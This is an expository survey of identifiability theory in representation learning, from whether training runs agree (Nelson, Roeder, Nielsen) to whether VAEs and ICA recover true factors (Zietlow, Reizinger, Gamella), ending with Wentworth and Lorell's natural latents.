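Nelson and colleagues define agreement between runs in a way that applies to almost any model. Let S be the set of all parameter settings θ that minimize the expected loss, and let f_θ be the representation that a network with parameters θ computes. Let H be a group of transformations that one is willing to ignore, such as all rotations. The representation is statistically ε-nearly identifiable up to H if, for every θ and θ′ in S, some h in H satisfies

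‖f_θ − h ∘ f_θ′‖ ≤ ε

The norm is the largest distance between the two representations of any one input, ignoring inputs of probability zero. If ε is zero, the runs agree exactly after h is applied.

Structural identifiability compares each run with the truth instead. Let u(x) be the true latent variables behind the input x. The representation is structurally ε-nearly identifiable up to H if, for every θ in S, some h in H satisfies

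‖h ∘ f_θ − u‖ ≤ ε

Correctness implies consistency, because two runs that are both close to the truth are close to each other. Suppose one rotation brings run 1 within 0.05 of the true position and size of every disc, and another rotation does the same for run 2. Applying run 2's rotation and then undoing run 1's brings run 2 within 0.10 of run 1, since rotations preserve distances. With general linear maps, undoing the transformation could stretch the errors. Nelson and colleagues therefore assume it stretches them by a factor of at most C, and get a bound of 2Cε when each run is within ε of the truth.

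A procedure can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. The Darmois construction does this for the discs when it always starts from the left edge. Nelson and colleagues give a more familiar example, a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. With unlimited data, least squares always returns the linear function closest to the curve, so it correctly identifies that function but not the curve itself. Whether a model is structurally identifiable therefore depends on the choice of target u.

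In their position paper on self-supervised learning, Reizinger and colleagues draw almost the same distinction, between what they call relative and absolute identifiability. Relative identifiability concerns pairs of trained models, which may be different networks, whereas Nelson and colleagues compare runs of a single model. Absolute identifiability requires every trained model to be equivalent to the true one, with no margin of error. On Nelson and colleagues' reading, it fails whenever the true process lies outside the model class, as when one fits a line to a curve.

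Most theorems about ICA establish correctness, meaning that the method recovers the true sources, rather than only consistency, meaning that independent runs agree. Nelson and colleagues suggest that linear ICA helped to blur the two ideas. If the data are not a linear mixture of independent sources, there may be no linear way to split them into independent components, so few theorems about linear ICA establish consistency without also establishing correctness.

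### Degrees of agreement

The strength of an agreement depends on H. The table lists four choices of H, from the weakest agreement to the strongest. Each set of transformations includes all the transformations in the rows below it.

| Runs may differ by | Example with the discs | What removes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible nonlinear map | Position and size; left edge and Darmois rank | An output layer that reads the representation linearly and has enough labels |
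| Any invertible linear map | Position and size; left edge and size | Whitening |
| A rotation or reflection | Position and size; left and right edges, suitably scaled | ICA, if the representation is not Gaussian |
| Order and sign | Position and size; size and position counted from the right | Only a convention |

If decoders nearly preserve distances, the representations in equivalent solutions can differ only by a rigid map, up to an error, rather than by a nonlinear or general linear map. That rigid map may include a shift, which subtracting the mean removes.

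Agreement up to a linear map is enough for some purposes. If a linear classifier can predict the size of a disc from one run, a linear classifier can predict it from the other. But a single coordinate may stand for size in one run and for a mixture of size and position in the other. Someone who wants to apply an interpretation of individual coordinates from one run to the next needs agreement up to order and sign.

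The gap between these standards grows with the dimension. The smallest GPT-2 model represents each token with 768 numbers. A linear map between two such representations has 589,824 free entries, and a rotation has 294,528 free angles.

### Linear agreement at the last layer

For many networks in use, runs that make identical predictions must agree up to a linear map in their last layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for networks that compute the probability of a label y as

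p(y|x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′))

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Here f(x) is the representation of the input just before the output layer, with M coordinates, and g(y) is a learned vector for the label. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token. The formula also covers image classifiers, BERT (a language model that fills in missing words) and several self-supervised methods.

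The proof is short. Suppose that two runs, with functions f, g and f′, g′, give the same probabilities. Take the ratio of the probabilities of two labels a and b. The sums in the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

(g(a) − g(b))ᵀ f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))ᵀ f′(x)

Choose M pairs of labels whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both runs. Make the differences the columns of a matrix L for the first run and L′ for the second. The M equations then read Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and since L′ is invertible,

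f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x)

The matrix does not depend on x, so a single linear map relates the two representations of every input.

The diversity condition is that M suitable pairs exist, which requires at least M + 1 labels. GPT-2 has more than enough labels, because its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and its representations have at most a few thousand coordinates. A classifier with ten classes and 512 coordinates in its last layer does not meet the condition.

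*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows what can go wrong without the diversity condition. Its construction adds an extra coordinate q(x) to the representation, which the output layer ignores. Every prediction stays the same, but the representation may now contain anything that q measures, such as the background of a photograph. The diversity condition rules this out because it requires the differences between label vectors to span the whole space, which they can't do if every label vector is zero in the extra coordinate. Roeder and colleagues' theorem thus depends on the representation having no spare dimensions for information that the predictions don't use.

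Sevetlidis also trained classifiers on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. Classifiers trained under different constraints performed about equally well but had different representations.

Roeder and colleagues' theorem assumes identical predictions, which real training runs do not produce. The researchers used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to measure how close the runs' representations come to being linearly related. CCA finds linear combinations of two representations that correlate as strongly as possible. The mean of these correlations is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the representations, and 0 if they are linearly unrelated.

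The first experiment used a toy problem that met every assumption. Networks with a two-dimensional last layer sorted points in the plane into 18 classes, and the mean correlation between two runs reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. Another experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, to train self-supervised networks to match the top and bottom patches of an image. Agreement between runs increased with training time, the amount of data, and the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

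They also compared four GPT-2 models on about 2,000 sentences. Correlations between the models were much stronger in the last layer than in three earlier layers, as one would expect if the theorem explains the agreement. However, the four models differ in size, and the theorem covers only representations with the same number of coordinates.

### Inner layers

Most interpretability research looks at layers in the middle of a network, where the rest of the network processes the representation nonlinearly. Nelson and colleagues' main theorem concerns such layers. Split the network into an encoder f, which computes the representation, and a decoder g, which turns it into the output. Suppose that for nearby points z and z′ the decoder satisfies

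‖z − z′‖ / (1 + L) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖z − z′‖

If L is 0.01, for example, the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by at most about one per cent. If all optimal runs also give the same output for every input, then their representations agree up to a rigid map with an error of at most

ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the representation, the largest distance between any two of its points, and c_D is a constant that depends only on the number of coordinates D.

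The proof maps run 1's representation of an input to run 2's by applying run 1's decoder and then the inverse of run 2's decoder. This works because the two runs' outputs agree. Each step changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so together they change them by a factor of at most (1 + L)². A map that preserves all distances exactly must be rigid, and a theorem from 2001 limits how far a map that nearly preserves them can be from a rigid one.

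This is the first such result for a broad class of inner layers, but its bound is weak. For three coordinates, c_D is about 18.8. With L = 0.01, the bound on the error is then 2.7 times the diameter, which rules nothing out, because two representations of that diameter that share a point can never be more than two diameters apart. Reducing the bound to a tenth of the diameter would require an L of about 0.000014. The theorem is better evidence that reducing the decoder's distortion of distances improves agreement than it is of how well actual networks agree.

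It also needs assumptions that are hard to check. The decoder must be smooth and never map two points to the same output, and the points of the representation must fill a convex region. Text is discrete, so the representations of actual texts are separate points that don't fill a region. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on distances is hard to test. They argue it is plausible because earlier work found that weight decay, residual connections and other common techniques push networks towards preserving distances.

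Their application to language models has a gap as well. They treat the last layer as the output that all runs share, but Roeder and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the last layers agree up to a linear map, which can distort distances by any amount. One could avoid this by treating the tokens' log-probabilities as the output, but the final layer would then have to preserve distances too.

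A small experiment supports the trend. Nelson and colleagues trained 60 pairs of autoencoders on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with two latent variables and weight matrices that preserve lengths. The activation function multiplied negative values by a number α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the networks are linear, and lower values let the decoder distort distances more. After discarding 11 pairs that trained poorly, they found the best rigid map between the two autoencoders in each remaining pair. The error left after this mapping fell towards zero as the measured distortion fell, roughly along the curve that the theorem suggests.

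Agreement at the linear end is expected, because a linear autoencoder with such weights finds the plane that captures most of the data's variance, and two runs can differ only in the orientation of their axes within that plane. The intermediate values of α are more informative because the networks there were nonlinear and the error still followed the distortion.

### Fixing the rotation afterwards

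Two training runs can agree up to a linear map and still have different axes. Nelson and colleagues propose choosing the axes after training by running linear ICA on each representation separately. If a linear map relates the two representations, whitening them leaves only a rotation or reflection between them. ICA then looks for the least Gaussian axes, which are the same in both representations except for their order and sign.

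If the runs agree only up to an error ε, the error afterwards is at most Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ depend on the covariances and on the measure of non-Gaussianity. This holds as long as the search has one clear optimum, apart from order and sign, even if the coordinates aren't independent.

Nelson and colleagues tested this by aligning the representations of pairs of trained networks in four ways: matching coordinates by order and sign, running ICA on each network separately and then matching, fitting the best rigid map with a change of scale, and fitting the best linear map. The table gives the average distance between the two representations of the same input after alignment, as a fraction of the diameter. Masked autoencoders are networks that reconstruct partly hidden images.

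| Pair | Order and sign | ICA | Rigid map | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a small language model | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

In every pair of runs, a rigid map left much less error than matching coordinates did, so the runs did not share their axes. This was true even of the language models, although Adam, the standard optimizer for such models, breaks the symmetry between rotations.

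ICA recovered part of the difference. For Pythia it reduced the error from 0.219 to 0.202, which is 25 per cent of the improvement that the best rigid map achieved. For the other pairs it achieved 38 to 59 per cent. This is a real success for a method that sees only one network at a time until the final matching, but the axes it finds are still far from the same in both runs. (The same step also improved disentanglement scores on images with known factors, which is evidence about correctness.)

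The pattern across the rows fits the theory only loosely. Roeder and colleagues' theorem allows any linear map between two language models, so a linear map might fit Pythia much better than a rigid one, but its error was only 13 per cent lower. The bound for inner layers suggests that rigid maps should nearly suffice for masked autoencoders, but the linear map reduced the error by more than half.

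The measurements have two further limitations. Nelson and colleagues fitted the maps and computed the errors on the same data, which favours linear maps because they have the most free parameters. The Pythia and ResNet figures come from the layer just before the output, which Roeder and colleagues' theorem already covers. Only the masked autoencoder figures measure agreement in a layer that feeds a nonlinear decoder.

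### Close predictions, unrelated representations

Real runs never make exactly the same predictions, so it matters whether Roeder and colleagues' theorem still approximately holds when predictions differ slightly. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between them while their representations are far from linearly related.

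A classifier with four labels and a two-dimensional representation illustrates the construction. In model 1, the label vectors for cat, dog, car and ship point east, north, west and south, and all have length ρ. Each image's representation has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label's vector. Model 2 swaps the label vectors for dog and car, along with the representations of their images, and is otherwise the same.

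Both models give an image of a cat the same probability of being a cat, and differ only in how they divide the rest. With ρ = 5, model 1 gives cat a probability of 98.7 per cent, dog and ship about 0.7 per cent each, and car almost nothing. Model 2 swaps the figures for dog and car. The KL divergence between the models is 0.033 nats. With ρ = 10 it falls to 0.00045 nats, because both models then give almost no probability to the classes other than cat.

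The representations have not changed. In model 1 the cats lie opposite the cars, and in model 2 they lie opposite the dogs. A linear map sends opposite points to opposite points, so no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other. The mean canonical correlation stays at 0.5 however large ρ becomes. Nielsen and colleagues simulated a larger example in which this correlation stayed at or below 0.001 while ρ rose from 3 to 18 and the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats.

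This does not contradict Roeder and colleagues' proof, which uses the ratios between the probabilities of all labels, including very unlikely ones. The KL divergence weights an error in a label's log-probability by that label's probability. As the unlikely labels become rarer, errors in their ratios barely affect the KL divergence, even though those ratios determine the arrangement of the representation.

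The problem is severe in ordinary classification. If each image has exactly one correct label, the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, but never reaches its minimum. Nielsen and colleagues show that two models can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss on such data while their representations remain far from linearly related. Nelson and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that every label has a positive probability for almost every input. That is reasonable for text, where almost any token might come next, but most tokens are so unlikely that a model can get the ratios of their probabilities badly wrong with almost no increase in loss.

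Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional last layer, in which the images of each category formed a cluster. Some clusters, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run, but others were neighbours only in some runs. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. These two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

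The rearranged clusters resemble those in the construction, but the two runs' predictions were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats in either direction. The runs performed equally well despite these different predictions. The experiment therefore shows that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations, but it does not show how often nearly identical predictions come from dissimilar ones. Using only two dimensions may also exaggerate the effect. Ten clusters arranged around a centre have only two immediate neighbours each, so the network can keep only some categories together. With more dimensions, one cluster can be close to many others at once.

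### A stricter distance

Nielsen and colleagues also found a distance between models that does guarantee similar representations. It compares log-probabilities directly, so an error counts equally whether the label is likely or not. Let y₀ be a reference label, and let ψ(y) be the standard deviation, over all inputs, of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x). The main part of the distance is the largest value over the labels y of

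√Var[log p(y|x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y|x)/ψ′(y)]

together with the same expression for the log-probability of y₀. The variance is again taken over the inputs. A further part exchanges the roles of inputs and labels, and two small terms make the whole a proper distance. In the simulation where the KL divergence almost vanished, this distance stayed at about 1.32.

If the distance between two models is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates in each representation. Nielsen and colleagues compute this dissimilarity after a linear change of coordinates that makes the two representations comparable. It lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two coordinates and about 0.00065 for 768. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers were about 1.55 apart, so the bound was not informative for them.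 Ordinary training does not optimize for a small distance of this kind, because errors on unlikely labels do not affect its loss. The bound can be used to check two trained models, but it does not ensure that training will produce similar ones.

Any agreement beyond what the loss enforces has to come from inductive biases, and network width appears to be one of them. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in the plane by their angle, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, hidden layers of between 16 and 256 units, and twenty seeds for each setting. In wider networks, the distance between runs was smaller on average and varied less, and the representations were more alike. Roeder and colleagues found a similar trend on real images, where their self-supervised networks agreed more closely as the number of hidden units grew.

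In the experiment on angles, Nielsen and colleagues kept only networks with an accuracy above 90 per cent. With six classes, they dropped four of the twenty narrowest networks and none of the widest. The comparison leaves out some of the narrow runs most likely to disagree, so width may have a larger effect than they measured.

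## Whether the selected solution matches the true factors

Training runs can all reach the same solution without recovering the true factors. Structural identifiability concerns whether they recover those factors, which depends on the data as much as on the learner. For example, a VAE's loss favours latent variables that change the image in perpendicular directions. This bias leads towards the true factors if their effects on the image are perpendicular, but away from them if their effects overlap.

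If this account is right, a small change of the right kind in how the factors affect the images should make a successful method fail, even if the learner and the factors stay the same. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested this in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* on the VAEs that led the disentanglement benchmarks.

### Altered images with the same factors

A VAE's encoder adds only a little noise to each active latent variable, so the reconstruction error this noise causes depends on how the decoder behaves close to each image. Zietlow and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a cloud of points made up of small clusters. A linear VAE aligned its axes with the directions in which the whole cloud varied most, as PCA does, while a nonlinear VAE aligned them with the directions of variation inside the clusters. Very slight changes to the images might therefore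 rotate a VAE's axes, provided the changes affect how neighbouring images differ.

To find suitable changes, the researchers used the disagreement between runs. Some β-VAEs separated the factors and others, trained on the same images, did not, which suggested that training can reach any of a few orientations, depending on the seed. They examined four successful and four unsuccessful runs on Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered scenes also known as 3DShapes. The successful runs stored wall colour and scene orientation in separate latent variables. The unsuccessful runs all mixed the two in much the same way. On a plot of the two latent variables, wall colour determined the direction from the centre and scene orientation determined the distance from it.

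The procedure has three steps.

1. Train a β-VAE several times, compute each run's mutual information gap (MIG) from the true factors, and keep the best and the worst run.
2. Freeze both encoders and continue to give them the original images. Train a further network to add a faint pattern to each image, while the two decoders learn to reconstruct the altered images. The pattern network minimizes the entangled model's reconstruction error minus the disentangled model's, so it learns patterns that make the entangled representation the more useful of the two.
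3. Add the patterns to the whole data set and train new models on it.

The pattern network takes the true factors and compresses them into a single number before generating the pattern. If that number depends on both wall colour and orientation, changing either one changes the same pattern, so their effects on the image overlap. The patterns are weak, changing no pixel by more than 0.175 on Shapes3D, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The factors and their distribution do not change.

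The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the MIG on Shapes3D over ten seeds. β-TCVAE and FactorVAE both penalize dependence between latent variables. SlowVAE and PCL (permutation-contrastive learning) also use the order of images in time.

| Method | Original images | Altered images | Images with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 ± 0.31 | 0.09 ± 0.14 | 0.66 ± 0.05 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 ± 0.20 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.60 ± 0.11 |
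| FactorVAE | 0.27 ± 0.18 | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 ± 0.19 | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
| PCL | 0.44 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.07 |

A plain autoencoder, whose axes are not expected to match the factors, scored 0.06 on the original images, so the β-VAE lost almost all of its advantage. Scores vary widely between seeds, but the β-VAE's drop is still more than four times its standard error.

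The last column is a control in which random noise of the same maximum size did not lower any VAE's MIG on Shapes3D, so the structure of the patterns caused the fall in MIG, rather than their strength. Zietlow and colleagues also retuned each method's main penalty on the altered images. The scores recovered somewhat only under strong penalties, when the models began to switch off latent variables that they needed. The researchers discarded runs with fewer active variables than factors, which is reasonable because such a model cannot represent every factor separately.

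The results on dSprites, the simple white shapes, are less clear. The β-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07 on altered images, but noise alone lowered it to 0.14, and FactorVAE scored lower on noisy images (0.16) than on altered ones (0.20). The researchers explain that dSprites images differ little from one another, so noise hides weak factors such as orientation. Noise also accounts for part of the effect on Shapes3D under some other scores. For example, the β-VAE's DCI score fell from 0.73 to 0.43, and noise alone produced more than half of that drop. Even so, all four VAEs did worse on the altered Shapes3D images than on the noisy ones under each of the four scores.

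Theorem 1 proves that, for any given method, some equivalent model generates the same images from different factors, which the method fails to recover. The experiment by Zietlow and colleagues complements this result. By changing the images while keeping the factors fixed, they identified a specific feature of the data that one family of methods depends on.

### An identifiable model that failed

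SlowVAE's MIG fell from 0.53 to 0.13, which is surprising because its model class has an identifiability proof. SlowVAE learns from pairs of successive images and assumes that only a few factors change much from one image to the next. Under that assumption, the distribution of the data determines the factors.

SlowVAE's identifiability proof may still be correct, because identifiability is a property of the model and applies to solutions that fit the data perfectly. But like other VAEs, SlowVAE maximizes an ELBO with a diagonal encoder, which favours certain orientations for reasons unrelated to time. Zietlow and colleagues infer that SlowVAE owed its success more to the local structure of the images than to the sparse changes between them. An identifiability theorem therefore cannot guarantee that training finds the true factors if the training objective differs from the one the theorem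 assumes.

PCL also uses time, but has no ELBO. It uses logistic regression to train a classifier to distinguish images in their real order from images in a shuffled order. Its score hardly changed, which shows that the altered images still contain enough information to recover the factors as well as before. PCL is an imperfect control for the β-VAE because both its loss and its input differ. The comparison with SlowVAE is closer, and shows that information about time does not protect a method by itself. PCL resisted the patterns but scored lower than the β-VAE on the original images, at 0.44 compared with 0.60.

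### Whether ordinary data suit the bias

Someone who relies on VAEs can reply that real images aren't designed to make them fail, whereas the pattern network was given the true factors and optimized directly against the disentangled solution. Unaltered images may usually have the helpful structure that the network removed, but Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data reliably have it.

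There is some reason to expect the true factors to change an image in nearly perpendicular directions. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, two random directions of change are typically only about one degree away from a right angle. But the effects of real factors are not random. Two factors that both move the edge of an object, such as the position of a disc's left edge and the disc's radius, change the same pixels.

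Simon and colleagues go further and make perpendicular effects part of the definition of a factor. On their view, each factor should control its own aspect of the observation, even if the factors are statistically dependent. Altitude and temperature are correlated, for example, but a heated room on a mountain shows that they can vary separately. Under this definition, a method cannot be faulted for a bias toward perpendicular directions. But factors in this sense may not be the quantities people care about. Most people would still describe the altered Shapes3D images by wall colour and orientation, even where their effects overlap.

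*DSReg* (2026) uses a different definition, in which each factor must affect a different set of observed variables and the effects must not cancel. Neither this condition nor orthogonality implies the other, as the two edge measurements of the discs show. Position and size have perpendicular effects, but both affect both edges, so they fail the *DSReg* condition. The program that specifies the left edge and the radius meets it, because changing the left edge moves both edges while changing the radius moves only the right one, but these effects are not perpendicular.

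Unaltered data can also be unsuited to a VAE. *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L₁ Regularization* (2021) describes a data set of three identical black dots that move independently on a white background. Moving either of two dots changes the image equally strongly, and the two changes are perpendicular unless the dots overlap. The same is true of moving both dots together and moving them apart, so local variance gives no reason to describe the image by one pair of movements rather than the other. The researchers therefore expected β-VAEs to fail to isolate the individual dots.

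### Recovery when the effects are perpendicular

If correctness depends on a match, VAEs should recover the true factors from data chosen to suit them. Reizinger and colleagues, who also analyzed the ELBO, tested this on data generated from three uniformly distributed factors using Möbius transformations, which preserve angles and so keep the factors' effects perpendicular. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each latent variable with a true factor and averages the strength of the correlations. A value of 1 means perfect recovery.

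With less noise in the decoder, the correlation with the true factors rose and the columns of the decoder's Jacobian became more nearly orthogonal. A further test added a linear map after the Möbius transformation, which preserved volumes but made the factors' effects overlap. Across 100 seeds, recovery worsened as the overlap grew. This is useful evidence because the test varied the degree of overlap, and the overlap was not optimized to make the VAE fail.

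They also trained an ordinary VAE on images of simple shapes that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. In the best model, the correlations with the true factors were 0.996, 0.989, 0.933 and 0.989. As training went on, recovery of the factors improved and the decoder became closer to orthogonal.

The conditions were favourable. The researchers left out shape, which is discrete, and rotation, which is a problem because some shapes look the same after a turn. The VAE's prior came from the same family of distributions as the true factors. The four correlations describe only the best run. Reizinger and colleagues speculate that they succeeded because they had selected data whose factors have nearly perpendicular effects, and that the data in Locatello and colleagues' large study presumably lacked this property. The experiment shows that an unsupervised VAE can recover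 the factors of suitable images, but not how common such images are.

Independence of the factors seems to matter less than one might expect. When Simon and colleagues added their orthogonality penalty to normalizing flows, the flows recovered strongly dependent factors about as well as independent ones. Every combination of factor values could still occur in the dependent data, as their theorem requires.

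### Data that nearly preserve distances

The structural identifiability theorem by Nelson and colleagues relies on a different match between learner and data. Their result for inner layers is that two runs agree up to a rigid map, within some error, if their decoders nearly preserve small distances. The structural identifiability theorem uses the same proof but replaces the second run with the process that made the data. It assumes that this process and the trained decoder each stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + δ, and that the autoencoder reconstructs every input perfectly. A rigid map then brings the learned representation to within c_D √(2δ + δ²) Δ of the true factors, which is the earlier bound with δ in place of L. If the factors are also independent and non-Gaussian, ICA removes the remaining rotation, leaving only their order and sign undetermined. The theorem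 also assumes that every factor has a variance of one, so a typical change in any factor must alter the data by about the same amount.

A process that preserves distances exactly is an isometry. Nelson and colleagues explain with a moving square why images might come close. Picture a white square 20 pixels wide on a black background. Shifting it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels white along its right side and 20 pixels black along its left. The change is the same wherever the square is, so equal steps in position produce equal changes in the image. Distance here means the length of the path through all the intermediate images. The direct distance between two images would not do, because it stops growing once the two positions of the square no longer overlap. (The full calculation also blurs the edges slightly, since an image with sharp edges does not change smoothly.)

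If the square's size varies too, the process is no longer an isometry, because each step changes twice as many pixels when the square is twice as wide. Size and position still have perpendicular effects. Enlarging the square brightens both sides, while shifting it brightens one side and darkens the other, so the contributions to the inner product cancel. If the size is bounded above and below, so is the distortion, and the theorem applies.

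But the theorem's guarantee is weak even for squares. If the squares can move in both directions and the largest is three times as wide as the smallest, the bound on the error is more than ten times the diameter of the representation. So the theorem is a reason to try training a plain autoencoder with weight decay, which encourages decoders that preserve distances, and then running linear ICA on its latent variables, but it is not much of a guarantee that this works.

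Nelson and colleagues tested the recipe on four sets of images. The table gives modularity, the degree to which each latent variable encodes only one factor. The figures in the last two columns come from earlier work by other researchers. The quantized autoencoder restricts each latent variable to a small set of values.

| Images | Plain autoencoder | Autoencoder and ICA | β-VAE | Quantized autoencoder |
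|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Falcor3D, a rendered living room | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D, a rendered kitchen | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| MPI3D, photographs of a robot arm | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

On Shapes3D, applying ICA to the autoencoder's latent variables more than doubled their modularity, while a measure of how much they captured about the factors stayed at 0.99. The autoencoder had already learned the factors, but its latent axes were not aligned with them. This fits the earlier argument that a plain autoencoder's loss does not determine the orientation of its latent space.

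These are best-case results, because the researchers used the true factors to choose the strength of weight decay and when to stop training. They did this to follow the protocol of the earlier work, which makes the comparison with the other methods fairer. But someone who didn't know the true factors would have to make these choices another way and might end up with a worse model. Each setting had only three runs, so small differences, such as 0.64 versus 0.60 on Isaac3D, mean little.

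The researchers also departed from the theorem by running ICA without whitening. They left it out because the autoencoders had twice as many latent variables as factors, and whitening would have amplified the noise in the many inactive ones.

### Photographs, cells and a light tunnel

The gain from ICA almost disappeared on MPI3D, the only one of the four data sets made of photographs. The cause is unclear, because this is a single data set and photographs differ from rendered scenes in many ways. The result fits a common complaint, made in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), that methods with theoretical guarantees work only on simple data sets. The paper adds that the factors behind real data may be unknown or much more complex than those in the benchmarks.

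When the true factors are unknown, researchers can still test whether a representation is useful. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of stained cells. Some of the cells were genetically altered and others were controls. Such images also vary for technical reasons, such as differences between the plates that hold the cells, and a classifier can rely on this variation instead of on biological differences. So the researchers trained classifiers to recognize altered cells on some plates and tested the classifiers on other plates.

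They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen changed cell image above a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the six genes they report, the original representation scored 0.69, the whitened one 0.72, and the whitened one with ICA 0.73. Randomly rotating the whitened representation gave 0.70. ICA gave the best score for every gene.

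The random rotation is a good control because it keeps the information and changes only the axes. The axes matter because the classifiers were decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. ICA also concentrated the information about the genetic changes in fewer coordinates. The improvement is consistent but small. It shows that the new axes help classifiers work on unfamiliar plates, but not that they match the true biological factors, which nobody has measured.

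Measuring correctness on real data requires a physical system whose factors the experimenter controls. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarizing filters between them. The five factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. They also built a simulator that produces similar but noise-free images from the same factors.

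One study tested three methods that use information beyond separate, unlabelled images. One of them, a contrastive method with an identifiability proof, compares ordinary data with data in which one factor at a time is shifted. Its mean correlation with the true factors was 0.891 on simulated images but only 0.285 on real ones. On the real images, it inferred very different causal relations between the factors in each of its five runs.

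The real images did contain the necessary information, because a network trained with labels could recover all five factors from them. Gamella and colleagues blame noise, since the method assumes the factors determine the image exactly. Random noise had not lowered the VAEs' MIG on Shapes3D, but the noise in the tunnel has more structure. The light flickers, and the strength of the noise at the camera depends on the filters' angles.

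Of the other two methods, one uses several simultaneous measurements and the other uses sequences in time. Both largely failed on the simulated data too, so the difference between real and simulated images cannot explain their failures. The method that used several measurements recovered the colours of the light, but not the angles of the filters. Gamella and colleagues could not determine whether unsuitable assumptions or difficulties in training were responsible. They also caution that only failure is informative in their test, since a method that works in a simple tunnel may still fail on more complicated data.

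## Natural latents and what they leave undetermined

Disentanglement methods try to recover every factor behind a data set, each in its own coordinate. A weaker goal is to guarantee that two learners' latent variables hold the same information about some part of the world, whatever coordinates each learner uses. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell proved such a guarantee for what they call natural latents. Their theorem places conditions on the latent variables and the learners' predictions, but not on how the learners were trained.

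### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem grew out of a conjecture in Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) that very different learners in the same world will come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. A gear, for example, contains a huge number of atoms, but you only need its angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. If balls bounce around in a closed box, chaos soon wipes out any knowledge of their exact positions and speeds, and only their number, their total energy and the box's volume remain useful.

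Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away from it.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

He regards the first two as empirical claims and hoped to prove theorems about the third. His motive is that people care about things like trees and other people, not about arrangements of atoms, so it would be much easier to tell an AI system what people want if it already had the same concepts.

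Theorem 1 does not refute the hypothesis, because the theorem covers arbitrary generative models, while the hypothesis is about the physical world that all these learners share.

### Mediation and redundancy

An example from *Natural Latents: The Concepts* shows what a shared concept might be. Alice draws a picture of random green and purple lines and sends only the green lines to Bob, who adds his own random purple lines. The two pictures have only the green lines in common.

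Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into two conditions on a latent variable Λ and two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The green lines do, as long as no purple line hides a green one. Mediation rules out latents with too little information, such as half of the green lines, which leaves out the other half that the pictures share. Redundancy rules out latents with too much information, such as the green lines together with Alice's purple ones, which Bob's picture doesn't show.

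Both conditions have approximate versions, with errors measured in bits (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip). The mediation error is the mutual information between X₁ and X₂ once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part.

The central theorem concerns two latents. If M satisfies mediation with error ε_med, and R satisfies redundancy with an error of at most ε_red for each part, then

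H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

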